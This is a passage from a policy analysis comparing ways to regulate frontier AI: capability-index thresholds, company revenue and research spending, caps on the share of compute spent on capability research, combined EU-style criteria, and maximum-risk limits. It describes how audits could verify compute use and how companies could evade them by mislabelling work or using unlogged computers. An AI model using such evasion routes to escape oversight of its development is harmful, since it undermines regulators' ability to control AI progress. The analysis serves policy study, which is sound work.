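Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. For ARC-AGI, d is 145.4 and s is about 0.2, based on the scores given earlier. Moving from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 48% to 72%. Moving from 170 to 175 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.7%, a difference of fewer than two tasks in 400. If a law named this benchmark, its scores would soon be too close together to distinguish a frontier model from one well behind it.

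An index avoids saturation if someone keeps adding harder tests. But each addition can shift the whole scale, so an unchanged model could cross a legal threshold. Freezing the index would prevent that but bring back saturation. A workable law would probably let an agency update the tests and adjust the threshold so that it still marks the same level of ability.

Harder tests also take a lot of work to prepare. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR measures models partly by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If a test had 100 tasks of 12 hours and three people attempted each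 one to establish its length, they would work 3,600 hours before anyone tested a model.

A regulator that relies on a single measure of capability can miss a change that other measures show. Epoch AI compared four measures and found that progress on three of them accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

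Companies' own scores are a poor substitute for a regulator's. According to an online note on Epoch AI, Anthropic's version of the ECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the two sets, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. A law that set a limit of 175 would have to specify whose scale applied and how much inference compute the model could use during the test.

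The most serious limitation is that nobody can test a model before it exists. A regulator could partly address this by forecasting a new model's score from the company's previous one. Ivanov cites an Epoch estimate that the best ECI scores rise by 16.6 points a year. If a company's last model scored 165, the regulator could assume that one finished six months later will score about 173 and apply the matching duties until tests show otherwise. The forecast would still be too low if there were a sudden improvement. By the rough conversion used earlier, a fivefold gain is worth 9 to 13 points, so the new model would score between 174 and 178.

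### Rules based on the company

A company-based rule applies to everything a large developer does, whatever architecture it uses. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the companies that develop frontier models instead of the individual models. Regulators could identify these companies by, for example, their revenue or research spending. California's SB 53 applies only to developers that reach 10^26 training operations, and uses revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties. A purely company-based rule would drop the compute condition.

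The table applies three rules to four invented developers. The spending limit of $1 billion a year is only for illustration.

| Developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Research spending over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company with the fivefold gain, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | no | yes | yes |
| New company with the same model, rich investors and no product yet | no | no | yes |
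| Small company that distils a strong open model for $1.5 million | no | no | no |
| Large bank that trains a small model for its staff | no | yes | no |

Research spending gives the most sensible results in the first, second and fourth cases. It includes failed runs and experiments, which the cost of a final training run excludes. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips to train V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding its earlier research. A rule based on the cost of one run would treat V3 as a minor project, while a rule based on research spending might cover a company with a large research programme even if its final run was cheap.

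None of the three rules covers a small company that distils a strong model. If the distilled model is dangerous, the only large company involved may be the developer of the original model. That developer can watch for attempts to copy its model, but can't recall the model if it is free to download. Company-based rules therefore work better for dangers that first appear at the frontier than for those that have already spread.

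Efficiency gains also weaken a spending limit over time. If a fivefold gain applied to a whole research programme, a competitor could spend $200 million to match a company that had spent $1 billion, and stay well below the limit. But the limit would still cover the richest companies, which are the most likely to reach a new ability first.

Financial accounts are fairly cheap to check because large companies already pay auditors. Companies could respond by splitting into subsidiaries or buying research from contractors, so a rule would have to combine the spending on all of these, as SB 53 does for the revenue of affiliated companies. Research spending is harder to define, since the same engineer may improve a model and maintain the service through which it is sold.

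### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, proposes limiting all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable. Companies would first disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move compute from capability research to serving customers and to other research, including safety. In the paper's illustrative disclosure, capability research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%.

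The capped share includes experiments, data generation, training more capable models and the company's own use of AI for any of these. It covers much of what a threshold for one training run leaves out, such as training a teacher model and using it to write solutions for its students. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI dramatically speeding up its own development) by a year. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

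Better algorithms weaken the cap on research compute because it limits chip time, not what the chips achieve. Cutting research's share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. An architecture five times as efficient would more than cancel that cut, since 15% of the chips could then do work that used to need 75%. Even without a sudden gain, efficiency improvements of 2.8-fold a year would make up for the cut in about 17 months. Because the cap is a percentage, the permitted amount also grows whenever the company buys more chips.

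The 17-month figure assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, but researchers need compute to find better ones. A cap should slow that work, especially the search for methods that help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. A company limited to the smaller experiments might reject the design. But the cap would not stop companies from using methods they discovered before it began, or methods that outsiders publish later.

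*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the plan's own website, describes how verification could work. Each company would log the type of chip and hours used for each computing job, and who or what started the job. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. Dean and Larsen suggest including these disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with real liability for false statements.

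They acknowledge that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to cheat. A company could use computers outside the system or label capability research as something else. They think further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

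Auditors would also need access to closely guarded information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a company may grant this access with restrictions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. An auditor can work under such restrictions, but the public has to trust the auditor's judgement.

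Lifland and colleagues suggest another restriction on AI research that doesn't depend on measuring efficiency. Companies could use a model to automate research only some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. The delay would be the same for the model with the fivefold gain as for any other. This would slow the use of AI to build better AI, but wouldn't stop the company from training or selling the new model.

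### Combined tests

The measures fail for different reasons, so a law can combine several. If a model must meet every condition to be covered, each added condition can exempt more models. New York's June 2025 bill, for example, required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. At Magic's price, 10^26 operations cost about $300 million, so any model that met the first condition would also meet the second. If the price fell to less than a third of that, the bill would exempt some models above 10^26 operations.

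The EU's rules work the other way and let the Commission designate a model that is below 10^25. An annex to the AI Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training dataset
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is
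- its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Suppose the developer in the example only wants to match its previous model. With the fivefold gain it needs 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the new model falls below the European threshold that the old one exceeded. The parameter count may be of little help, because a mixture-of-experts model can have a huge total but use little computation per token. Benchmark results would show that the new model is as capable as the old one, and the number of users would show whether it mattered commercially, but both might be available only after release. User numbers are also a poor measure of how widely an open-weight model is used, since people can run copies without registering.

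Lifland and colleagues propose combining rules on how companies use compute with capability tests, which could allow a quicker response. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish. The government would adjust these minimums according to the test results. If a new architecture made the remaining 5% much more productive, test scores would rise faster than intended and the government could tighten the rule, but only after the more capable model already existed.

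In the long term, Lifland and colleagues would prefer to set a maximum level of risk, assessed by independent experts. Unlike the other measures, this could favour a safer but less efficient architecture. A company might choose an architecture that needs ten times the compute if this lowered its assessed risk enough. They give a limit of 1% existential risk per month as an example, which would amount to about 11% over a year for a company that stayed at the limit. They admit that such assessments are subjective, which makes the rule easier for a careless or ill-intentioned government to misuse.

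The table below compares the measures, assuming that a regulator can see company records. Revenue and research spending don't change with the architecture, but a regulator can't use them to tell how capable a particular model is.

| Measure | Known before training | Comparable across architectures | Hard to game | Cheap to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | yes | no | fairly, if all training stages count | yes |
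| Pretraining loss | roughly, from small runs | partly, on shared test text | no, without technical auditors | partly |
| Capability index or tests | only as a forecast | mostly | partly, with private tests | no |
| Company revenue | yes | unaffected by architecture | fairly, if affiliates count | yes |
| Research spending | yes | unaffected by architecture | partly | fairly |
| Share of compute used for research | yes | no | only with thorough audits | no |
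| EU-style combined criteria | partly | partly | harder than compute alone | depends on the criteria used |
| Maximum level of risk | only as a forecast | yes, if the assessors are good | depends on the assessors | no |
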